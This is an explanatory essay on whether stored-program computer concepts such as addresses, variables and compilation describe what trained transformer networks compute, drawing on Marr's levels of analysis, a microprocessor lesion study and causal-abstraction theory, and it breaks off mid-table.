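# Whether addressed memory, compilation and other serial-computer concepts explain neural networks

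## How a serial computer and a neural network each compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose the general shape of the function, and a training procedure then sets the weights by making repeated small corrections based on examples. Nobody writes down the steps the finished network takes from a question to an answer, so researchers need some other way to describe what happens inside it. They borrow many of their terms from ordinary computers, describing the weights as a compiled program, the numbers the network computes along the way as memory, and certain patterns in those numbers as variables.

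Serial-computer terms are most common in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's internal parts how it produces its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. If the comparison is sound, much of what engineers know about software applies to networks, but otherwise researchers may spend years looking for variables and instructions that don't exist. Judging the comparison requires a fairly exact understanding of both serial computers and neural networks, mainly the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

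### The stored-program computer

*Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, 1946) describes the kind of machine that later became standard. Its main memory was to have 4,096 cells of 40 binary digits each. Every cell has a numerical address, a value that selects one place in memory for reading or writing, regardless of what is stored there. Twelve binary digits are enough to address any of the 4,096 cells. Writing a new number into a cell erases the old one.

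The same memory holds the program. Each instruction has 20 binary digits, 12 for an address and 8 for an operation, such as adding or storing. The machine also has a few registers outside the memory, each of which holds a single item. One, the accumulator, holds the number the machine is working on. Another, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction. The machine fetches the instruction at that address, adds one to the counter, carries out the instruction and begins again. A jump instruction puts a different address into the counter, either always or only when the number in the accumulator is not negative, so a program can repeat a stretch of instructions or choose between two stretches of them.

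Here is a program of three lines:

`b = 8`
`q = b`
`print q`

No machine of this kind can run these lines as they stand. A compiler, which is itself a program, first translates them into numbered instructions. Suppose, for simplicity, that each cell holds one instruction, and that the compiler has set aside cell 20 for b and cell 21 for q and has put the number 8 into cell 22. The run then goes like this:

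| Program counter | Instruction at that address | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | copy cell 22 into the accumulator | accumulator holds 8 |
| 1 | copy the accumulator into cell 20 | b is now 8 |
| 2 | copy cell 20 into the accumulator | accumulator holds the value of b |
| 3 | copy the accumulator into cell 21 | q is now 8 |
| 4 | copy cell 21 into the accumulator | accumulator holds the value of q |
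| 5 | print the accumulator | 8 appears |
| 6 | stop | |

The instructions now refer to b and q only by their addresses, 20 and 21, and none of them contains the number 8. If cell 22 held 5, the same seven instructions would print 5. This makes b a variable in the full sense, because the program links a name to a value in a way that lets one procedure work for any value. The order of the instructions also matters. If those for the second line ran before those for the first, q would receive whatever was already in cell 20.

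A compiler that optimizes more might determine that the answer is always 8 and produce only two instructions, one to print 8 and one to stop, with no cell for b or q. This would still be a correct compilation, because a compiler only has to preserve what the program does.

The machine can also calculate with addresses, because they are numbers. Burks and colleagues included an instruction that replaces the address inside another instruction, so the same code can work on data in different parts of the memory.

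Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, argue that the phrase "stored program" has come to cover several separate ideas. They distinguish a style of writing programs (numbered instructions, a normal sequence, jumps), an arrangement of parts (memory, control, arithmetic, one operation at a time) and a choice of hardware. Von Neumann chose to perform one operation at a time to save components, since a single central adder could replace the adding circuits that the earlier ENIAC computer had in each of its accumulators. This practical origin is a reason to be cautious about treating serial operation as part of what computing means.

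### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for translation. Many later language models keep only the half that produces text. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes that version, its training and its use in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. For a sense of scale, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a recent model with 229.9 billion weights.

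Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (200,064 tokens in MiniMax-M2). The network replaces each token with a vector, or list of numbers, from a table that has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In MiniMax-M2, each vector has 3,072 entries. The network also needs a signal of each token's position. Without one, as Phuong and Hutter put it, the network would treat a sentence as a bag of words. Vaswani and colleagues supplied this signal by adding a second vector that depends only on the position.

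From here on there is one vector at each token position, and researchers call it the residual stream. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 62 of them in MiniMax-M2. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block reads the vector $x$ and adds something to it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{feedforward}(x)$$

(The formulas leave out a step that rescales the numbers before each block.) At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the blocks so far have added. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some layer actively cancels it. Writing to a memory cell, by contrast, destroys what was there.

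Attention is the step that moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads that work side by side, each with its own weights. Within a head, three weight matrices turn the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ into three shorter vectors: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and takes the average of the values in those shares:

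$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Another matrix brings $o_i$ back to full length, and the head adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all positions at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d_k})V$, where softmax is the step that turns scores into shares.

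If an attention head processes three tokens with scores of 4, 1 and 0 after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, their shares are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the output is mostly the first token's value. If the top score is 12 instead of 4, the other two tokens together get less than one part in 40,000. The formula always blends the values, but when the top score is far enough above the others, the result is hard to distinguish from selecting a single item.

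The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), identifies this as kernel smoothing, a method from 1964 that estimates an unknown value by averaging known ones according to their similarity. The words "key" and "value" seem to come from the associative array, a data structure in which a program uses a key to look up a value. Shalizi finds the name "attention" misleading, because human attention is selective and this formula gives some weight to everything. He is right about the formula, but that doesn't settle what trained heads do, since training may push the scores to values where the blending is negligible.

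The feed-forward block works at each position separately. In the original design it is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

which stretches a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. The weights are the same at every position and differ from layer to layer. MiniMax-M2 has 256 smaller blocks of this sort in each layer and uses only 8 of them for any one token, so about 9.8 billion of its weights take part in processing a token.

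After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A layer can process all positions in parallel, which was the main advantage claimed for the transformer in 2017. Earlier recurrent networks needed as many successive steps as there were tokens, while a self-attention layer needs a constant number, whatever the length of the text. The layers themselves must run in order, because each needs the previous one's output. The architecture has no program counter and no jump, so every layer runs once, in the same order, for every input.

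### Writing text one token at a time

A forward pass produces probabilities for the next token. To write a sentence, the surrounding software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. No position can use information from later ones, so the keys and values of the earlier text stay the same from run to run, and the software stores them in the KV cache. In a standard transformer the cache only saves computation, because everything in it could be recomputed from the text and the weights. It uses a lot of memory, so some newer designs change the network to shrink it. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts that model's cache at roughly 2% of the size a common earlier design would need, partly because some layers merge neighbouring entries.

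Many current models also write intermediate text, called chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes input to later passes, so the computation can continue for far more steps than the network has layers. The link from one pass to the next is narrow. In the formal model in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), each decoding step ends by mapping a vector to a single token from a fixed alphabet. The cached keys and values also carry over, but they are determined entirely by the tokens and the weights.

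### What stays fixed and what changes

During training, gradient descent measures the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised it. Phuong and Hutter write the update as $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \text{loss}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. The weights stay fixed after training. They consist of the token vectors, the query, key and value matrices, the feed-forward matrices and the final matrix. The number of layers and their order were set before training began. The weights do not include the training text, and Shalizi notes that they take up far less room than the text would.

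Apart from the weights, the numbers in a transformer change with each input. Researchers call these numbers activations, and they include the residual stream, the queries, keys and values, the attention shares and the output probabilities. A stored-program computer can keep instructions and data in one memory and overwrite either, but a transformer in ordinary use never changes its weights while processing or generating text.

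### Chip, architecture and learned computation

The computer that runs a neural network uses addressed memory and compiled code, but this doesn't settle whether those concepts explain the network itself. Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on eight Nvidia processors with highly optimised code for multiplying matrices, which fetches numbers from addressed memory. But the same kind of network can run on different hardware. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a language model trained entirely on AMD chips. The chip's operations can also change while the network's output stays the same. Elhage and colleagues rewrite attention so that two of its matrices merge into one, which makes it easier to understand but, as they acknowledge, very inefficient to run.

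The architecture is the general plan of a network, including its layers, attention formula and sizes. Several architectures are in use. Some models in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) restrict attention in certain layers to a window of nearby tokens, or replace it with a "linear" form that needs less computation, so a finding about the standard transformer may not hold for all of them. We can also infer very little from the architecture about what a particular network does, because the same 50 lines of pseudocode describe both a network with random weights, which produces gibberish, and one that can write software.

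Two networks with the same architecture, running on the same chip, can learn different computations, and serial-computer terms have to be judged by whether they describe those computations. For example, two trained transformers might both receive the three-line program above as plain text and give nearly all their probability to 8 as the output. In one, a head in an early layer might copy the 8 to the place where the text sets q equal to b, and a later head might fetch it from there at the print line. In the other, the heads might simply favour any digit that has appeared in the text. If the line `c = 3` were added to the program, the second network would have no basis for preferring 8.

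You can't see the difference at a glance from the individual weights, either. Shalizi shows that rotating a head's queries and keys together changes every number in both matrices but leaves the predictions exactly the same. A programmer can likewise renumber memory cells without changing what a program does, but a rotation can also spread a quantity from one coordinate across all of them.

(The division into chip, architecture and learned computation is not the same as the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, which separate what a system computes and why, by what steps, and in what physical parts.)

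Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, takes the borrowed vocabulary about as far as anyone, likening weights to a program binary and activations to a program's memory, and calls the analogy "quite deep". For that to be right about the learned computation, the following concepts would have to find something in it that answers to them:

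- address: an internal value that selects a place in the network's state for reading or writing, whatever that place contains;
- variable: a part of the state that carries the value of b, say, with later steps that use it in the same way for any value;
- instruction order: steps that follow one another because each needs the result of the one before, with something that settles which comes next;
- program: a description of those steps, present in the weights, that the rest of the network carries out;
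- compilation: a translation into weights from some other program that does the same thing.

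## Marr's three levels and where the parts of a network fall

Addresses, variables and programs belong to an account of how a system does its job. Someone could know exactly what a network prints for every three-line program, or have a printout of all its weights, and still not know whether it uses a variable. The neuroscientist David Marr drew up the best-known scheme for separating these kinds of knowledge. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) traces the scheme to his disappointment with a theory he had published in 1969, which described the cerebellum as a simple memory for motor skills. He came to think that even if the theory was right, it gave little help to anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm.

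### The cash register

Marr's main example is a supermarket cash register. A description at the computational level gives the function the machine computes and the reasons that function suits the task. The register adds because addition meets shoppers' expectations of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods shouldn't affect the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Buying an item and returning it should come to zero. Marr writes that these rules define addition, which is slightly too strong, because the cube root of $a^3 + b^3$ also obeys all of them. A register using that formula would charge 1.26 dollars for two items at a dollar each.

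The algorithmic level describes how the machine does the computation, which means how it represents the inputs and outputs and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The usual method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying works in decimal and binary but not in Roman numerals, so the choice of procedure depends on the representation. The representation also makes some facts easier to see than others, so powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal and powers of two in binary.

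The implementation level covers the physical parts. A child using a pencil and a cash register using transistors may follow the same procedure for adding. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that plays perfect tic-tac-toe.

Sorting a list is another example. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, names three sorting procedures that introductory computer science courses teach: quicksort, bubble sort and insertion sort. Bubble sort runs through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Quicksort picks one item, puts smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, then does the same to each side. Both produce the same list, but for 1,000 items bubble sort may need 499,500 comparisons, while quicksort needs about 11,000 on average. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026),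 a paper on AI consciousness, lists different physical ways to carry out a sort: Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC and a person sorting index cards by hand.

Marr's levels also apply to the two imagined networks that read `b = 8`, `q = b`, `print q`. The networks compute the same function as long as the program contains only one digit, but they differ at the algorithmic level because one follows the assignments and the other favours any digit in the text.

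The scheme had four levels when Marr developed it with Tomaso Poggio in the 1970s. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, lists the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms to which the algorithm is committed, and the hardware that realises those mechanisms. By 1982 mechanism and hardware had become a single level, though it would have been better to keep them separate for neural networks.

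### Coupled, but only loosely

Marr describes the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". He writes that there is a wide choice at each level, and that each raises issues that are rather independent of the other two. This view includes the claims that one algorithm can run on many machines and that researchers can work out the algorithm without first settling the hardware, but the first claim can be true even if the second is false.

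Marr was more guarded in an imagined dialogue with a critic near the end of *Vision* (1982). When the critic asks whether the levels are really independent, the answer is "Not really". The algorithm depends on the hardware as well as on the task, and only the computational theory is fairly independent of the rest. But Marr concedes that even this theory can depend on the hardware. Neurons may have no easy way to carry out the best method of judging an object's shape from its shading. People would then use a poorer method, and a theory of the best one would not describe what they do.

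Both claims hold for a designed computer because engineers make them hold. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog post by a neuroscientist, describes how each layer of a computer hides its internals from the layers above and below and connects to them through a stable interface. A processor's instruction set is one such interface. A compiler's author needs to know which instructions exist and what they do, and the chip's designer can rearrange every transistor as long as the instructions still do the same things.

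Nobody designed brains to keep Marr's levels separate, and Pillow, who once taught the levels with enthusiasm, argues that we have no good reason to expect them to be separate there. He quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who pointed out that if the connections are the computation, Marr's advice to treat algorithm and implementation as different problems is simply wrong. Pillow adds that in deep learning, the architecture and the learning rule are often fundamental to what a network can compute. He also criticizes the algorithms Marr arrived at by starting from the task of seeing. Pillow calls them dead ends, and networks trained on large datasets later surpassed them.

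The research record is the weaker part of this case. It is evidence against Marr's advice to begin at the top level, but the division into levels could still be sound even if that advice is wrong. Pillow himself gives an example where beginning at the top worked. In 1948, long before anyone had experimental evidence of such circuits, Lloyd Jeffress proposed that animals locate a sound by passing the signals from the two ears through delay lines. Movshon's point is harder to answer because it concerns whether the system has these levels at all.

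Engineers designed the boundary between the chip and the trained network, and it holds well, so they can move the same weights to a different make of processor and get practically the same output. No one designed a boundary inside the network. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to improve one score, and it never fixes a representation first and leaves the details for later. If an early layer begins to write the value of b in a different form, training adjusts the later layers that read it, so no interface has to stay stable.

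Marr's claim about machines still holds inside the network, because Shalizi's rotation of queries and keys gives endlessly many sets of weights for any one algorithm. His claim about research is more doubtful. Training may or may not cleanly separate the parts that hold values from the parts that use them, and researchers can find out only by examining the particular network. The architecture also limits which functions the network can learn, much as in Marr's shading example. If every layer attends only to a short window of text, the full stack of layers can carry information only a limited distance, and a definition of b beyond that distance can't affect the answer, whatever the training objective rewards.

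### Placing the parts of a network

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to neural networks put the same parts at different levels. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) assign the training objective, usually predicting the next token, to the computational level. They assign representations and processes that a researcher infers from behaviour, as a psychologist would, to the algorithmic level. Models that describe pictures, for example, sometimes report a red circle when shown a red square and a blue circle, and Ku and colleagues take such errors as a sign that the model processes several objects in parallel with shared features. They assign everything a researcher finds by looking inside the network to the implementation level, including neurons, circuits and the results of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations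 down into a larger set of interpretable features.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, agree about the objective but move features up to the algorithmic level. They treat sparse autoencoders, and probes that try to read a property off the activations, as tools for that level. Only units, attention heads, weights and layers remain at the implementation level. Their example is a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. A computational claim is that the model completes sentences grammatically. An algorithmic claim is that it finds the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, and then chooses the verb. An implementation claim is that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number.

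*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes an earlier scheme, proposed by Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed in 2020. For a network that learns to act for rewards, the scheme puts the learning algorithm at the algorithmic level, and the architecture and optimizer (the routine that updates the weights) at the implementation level. Davies and Khakzar object that this describes how the network is trained but not what the trained network represents or does.

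| Part | Ku and colleagues | He and colleagues | Hamrick and Mohamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | computational | computational | computational |
| Learning algorithm | not placed | not placed | algorithmic |
| Architecture | implementation, as units and circuits | implementation, as heads and layers | implementation |
| Learned features | implementation | algorithmic | not placed |
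| Weights | implementation | implementation | not placed |

The disagreement over learned features arises because Ku and colleagues sort evidence by its kind, with behavioural experiments on one level and measurements of the interior on another, while He and colleagues sort it by what it is about. The second approach is closer to that of Marr, who put representation at the algorithmic level and allowed that recordings from neurons can help to identify it. If a researcher examines the inside of a network and finds that one head copies the 8 to the place where the text sets q equal to b, the finding concerns a step in a procedure, even though it came from looking at the parts. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that the two lower levels are less distinct in neural networks.

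The philosopher Carlos Zednik gives another reason to distinguish features from weights. Networks often learn representations that don't map neatly onto individual weights. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), Zednik argues that in such cases, knowing the representation is more useful for explaining the output than knowing the weights. Similarly, the digit carried to the next column in the cash register explains the total better than a list of voltages does.

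On a stricter reading of Marr, neither features nor weights belong to the implementation level. That level covers how the algorithm exists physically, which for a language model means processors, memory chips and effects such as rounding errors. The whole trained network then counts as an algorithm. Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode for the transformer gives this reading some support, but Davies and Khakzar point out that we learn little from it. Without some interpretation of the network's interior, the representations are just "the vectors" and the algorithm is just "the forward pass", which is true of every transformer.

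The four levels of 1976 remove most of this difficulty because they separate mechanism from hardware. The chip is hardware. Attention heads, feed-forward blocks and their weights are mechanism. The learned features, and the steps that use them, are the algorithm. Designed computers have intermediate levels too. A programmer can treat an adder as an implementation, while someone wiring logic gates can treat it as a small algorithm. Calling something an "implementation" is therefore clear only if we say what it implements, and most arguments about where the weights belong arise because this is left unstated.

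The training objective looks like the easy case, since all three schemes agree on it, but it describes what the training rewarded and not necessarily what the network computes. Both of the imagined networks could come out of the same next-token objective, and an added line `c = 3` separates them. He and colleagues make a similar point when they say that large models have abilities well beyond the task that trained them, and that researchers should describe those abilities one by one. (How far a description of the task can explain a network without any account of its interior is a separate question.)

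A trained network is not a computational-level theory. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) argues this for research on how people process language. Researchers use language models to calculate a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, which measures how unexpected the word is. They then compare these values with human behaviour. Some regard this as a theory of the task alone, with no commitment about mechanism. The paper objects that anyone who picks the model that best fits the human data has also picked an algorithm, usually without knowing what it contains.

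### Algorithm or mere implementation: the dispute of 1985

In 1985 James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a model of human memory in which each experience slightly changes many connection weights, so that no memory has a place of its own. The psychologist Donald Broadbent objected that whether storage is distributed is a question about implementation. He argued that psychological experiments bear on the computational level, and that a distributed store could produce the same behaviour as one with a separate place for each item.

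Rumelhart and McClelland replied in *Levels Indeed!* (1985) that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level. They meant their network as an account of the representations and processes in memory, which made it a rival to other psychologists' accounts. Marr's work on vision supports their view that experiments can decide between such accounts. He writes that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and he gave up his own first algorithm for depth perception mainly because of experiments on human observers, though he kept the same computational theory. Broadbent is right that two systems can behave alike on a given set of tests, but his argument depends on the stronger claim that no test could distinguish them.

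Paul Smolensky, in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), described a "subconceptual" level between symbols and neurons. A symbolic account uses whole concepts and the rules that connect them. At the subconceptual level, the units stand for features finer than ordinary concepts, and a concept is a pattern of activity across many units. He held that the exact laws hold at this level and that rules about whole symbols only approximate them, as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

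Smolensky's proposal bears on whether a network's weights can be called a compiled program. If they are one in the strict sense, the program correctly describes the network for every input it covers, and the weights are only another form of the program. If Smolensky is right, the program is a good summary that is wrong in some cases, and only the lower-level description can predict which ones. A researcher could tell these possibilities apart by looking at where the program misdescribes the network, provided there is a definite standard for matching the network's internal states to the program's steps.

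*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that modern networks undermine much of the evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level of human thought, because the networks behave similarly to people. The paper keeps a role for symbols at the computational level, and notes that the networks learn from language, formal languages, computer code and mathematics, which are themselves symbolic systems. On this view, the rules of Python could correctly describe what a network has to get right when it reads `q = b`, whether or not anything inside it works like a Python variable.

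### A microprocessor as a test case

All of this assumes that researchers can work out a system's algorithm by examining its parts. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that assumption on a machine whose algorithm was already known, the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers that fetches and carries out instructions one at a time. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate and record all 3,510 of its switching transistors. They ran only the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall because the simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games.

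In neuroscience, a lesion is damage to one part of the brain, which can show what that part is needed for. Jonas and Kording imitated this by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each of three games still drew its first picture. All three games failed for 1,560 of the transistors, two failed for 200, and only one failed for 186. The rest made no difference. The transistors perform simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that one game happened to need at that point and another didn't, so a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed isn't specialized for Donkey Kong.

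Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a neuron firing. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the five they show have no direct connection with brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. They also applied Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. With this test, they correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, but in the game Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

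So the methods did detect real features of the machine, but they did not reveal its organisation, in which gates make up adders, adders make up an arithmetic unit, and a repeated cycle of instructions uses that unit. The 6502 has a program counter, registers and addressed memory, yet a complete set of recordings did not lead to an account of how they work together. So if a researcher uses similar methods on a language model and finds no addresses, the model may still have them.

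*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) extends the lesson from the chip to language models. Seol argues that since full knowledge of 3,510 transistors wasn't enough, the same approach can't succeed with the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, and that attention maps, probes and activation patching only yield correlations. This goes too far, because activation patching is an experiment that replaces an internal state and observes what happens to the output. The methods also failed on the chip for reasons other than its size, so size isn't the decisive factor.

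A chip may also be a poor stand-in for a brain or a network. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* makes this objection by pointing to the chip's engineered layers. The people who designed the transistors were hardly thinking about video games, so it would be odd if single transistors corresponded to anything in a game. Learning, by contrast, adjusts the parts of a brain or a network according to how well the whole performs, which may tie the parts more closely to things in the outside world. The paper offers this as a guess, supported by neurons that respond to a particular celebrity and by features in language models that researchers can turn up or down with predictable effects. Marr had noticed the same contrast, remarking that someone probing single elements of a computer would be unlikely to learn what they do, while probing brains this way had seemed more informative.

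The objection is also a good one because the Donkey Kong program was in the game's memory, not in the processor, so no lesion to the processor could have located it. A network's learned computation is in the weights that researchers examine. But the difference is smaller when the network reads a program as text. A head that fetches the 8 for q might fetch values for any variable in any program. Removing it would then break many programs, just as removing part of an adder does, and calling it "the q head" would repeat the Donkey Kong mistake of naming a general-purpose part after one of its uses.

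The successes also need careful interpretation, because the chip too had elements that responded strongly to brightness. A match between a unit's activity and something in the world is therefore weak evidence about what the unit does. Steering is better evidence, since a brightness-tuned transistor would presumably fail that test. Even so, the blog post acknowledges that nobody has a thorough mechanistic account of how a brain or a language model produces a given result. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a more basic problem: a brain may not break down into a hierarchy of modules as the chip does, in which case no such account would exist.

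Jonas and Kording thought that better theory would have helped them most. Just knowing that processors contain adders would have let them search for one. They also wanted experiments that isolate a single computation, for example by controlling exactly which code the chip was running. Researchers who study language models can choose every token of the input. They can also start with a specific candidate, such as a variable or an address, if they first decide which internal states would count as one.

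## What it takes for a network to implement a computation

Someone who describes a network's weights as a program may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the comparison is useful. Thinking of activations as memory might suggest good experiments, even if nothing in the network turned out to be a memory. A stronger claim is that the network and the program give the same output for every input in some stated range. The strongest is that they also share an internal causal structure, meaning that states inside the network correspond to the program's variables, and changing one of those states has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. The network implements the program only if this third claim is true.

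The distinction matters because quite different programs can compute the same function, as bubble sort and quicksort do. Suppose the input is four binary digits, $x_1$ to $x_4$. One program checks whether $x_1 = x_2$ and whether $x_3 = x_4$, then reports whether the two answers agree. Another does the same but pairs $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$. Both report "agree" exactly when the number of ones is even. They therefore give the same output on all 16 inputs, and nobody could tell from the outputs which program a network implements.

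### The rock that runs every program

To show that a system shares a program's causal structure, a researcher needs a rule for matching their states. The obvious rule requires a mapping under which the system's state changes mirror the program's. If the program goes from state 1 to state 2, the system must go from a state that maps to 1 to a state that maps to 2. *Computation in Context*, a 2024 paper on the problem, grants that this rule is attractive because it relies only on the familiar idea of a structure-preserving map and suits many kinds of computing machine.

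In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that under a rule like this, an ordinary rock implements every finite-state automaton, which is a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a machine that alternates between states A and B. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same state twice. If $s_1$ stands for the rock's states during the first minute, $s_2$ for those during the second, and so on up to $s_7$, we can define $a$ as "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and $b$ as "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$". The rock then goes through $a, b, a, b, a, b, a$, matching the machine's A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, because whoever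 draws up the mapping already knows the sequence it must produce.

Chalmers objects that the rock has matched only one run of the machine. The machine's table also covers what would happen in states that this run never reached, and its transitions must be reliable. Nothing in Putnam's construction guarantees that the rock would still have gone from $a$ to $b$ if the weather had been slightly different at 12:03. Chalmers doesn't object that $a$ and $b$ are unnatural states, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural ones.

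This reply is not enough. Many physical systems contain something like a clock, which reliably passes through a long series of states, and something like a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Chalmers shows that any system with both can satisfy all the what-if conditions for any automaton without inputs. Automata with inputs are harder to implement, but a system that also records every input it receives implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour as its own. For example, a device that always prints 0, with such a record and a dial, would implement a program that tests whether each number it receives is prime and then prints 0 either way.

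A transformer keeps such a record, because all the earlier tokens stay available to it. So if we described programs as sequences of single, undivided states, saying that a transformer implements a program would add almost nothing to saying that it gives the right outputs.

Chalmers prefers to solve this by dividing the states into parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of values, like the contents of a row of memory cells, and the table specifies how the next value of each part depends on the earlier values and the input. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. Since the parts can vary independently, the transitions must be correct even for combinations of values that never occurred, and a mapping made up after the fact will almost always fail this test. Searle's 1990 claim that a wall could implement the word processor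 WordStar fails for the same reason.

Chalmers admits two problems with his definition. First, a system in which every part records the whole history of every other part would still satisfy it. With three parts, such a system would triple in size at each step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after 100 steps, so it could not exist, but he would still like a definition that excludes it. Second, requiring the parts to occupy separate regions may be too strict, because computers with virtual memory move a variable's value to wherever there is free space. But the parts must be independent in some way, because otherwise dividing the system into parts places no extra constraint on it.

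According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), early studies sorted the hidden vectors of recurrent neural networks into states and described the network as a finite-state automaton. Most current work instead looks for circuits, which are graphs of components that affect one another.

### Two routes to the same result

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) turns the idea of matching causal structure into an exact condition. It treats both the program and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from others. Running the model means computing all the values in order. An intervention overrides one or more of the rules, for example by holding a variable at a fixed value, and lets everything downstream run as usual.

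Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the program. A mapping $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the program, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the program. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then carry it out on the program. The two routes must give the same result.

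In practice, researchers mostly use interchange interventions, a name for activation patching in which the replacement state comes from a run on another input. This ensures that every replacement value is one the network produces in a real run.

We can apply this to the program that compares $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$. Its variable $B_1$ is "yes" if $x_1 = x_2$, and $B_2$ is "yes" if $x_3 = x_4$. Here is a small network that computes the same function on binary digits, where $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$:

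$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

$$h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

$$a = h_1 + h_2, \quad b = h_3 + h_4, \quad y = |a - b|$$

An output of 0 means "agree" and any other output means "disagree". The hidden values $h_1$ and $h_2$ translate to "yes" for the program's variable $B_1$ when both are 0, and to "no" otherwise. The same rule translates $h_3$ and $h_4$ into a value for $B_2$.

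Now run the network on $(1,0,1,0)$ and replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values on $(1,1,0,0)$, where $x_1 = x_2$.

| Run | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $a$ | $b$ | Network's output | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input $(1,0,1,0)$ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, agree | no | no | agree |
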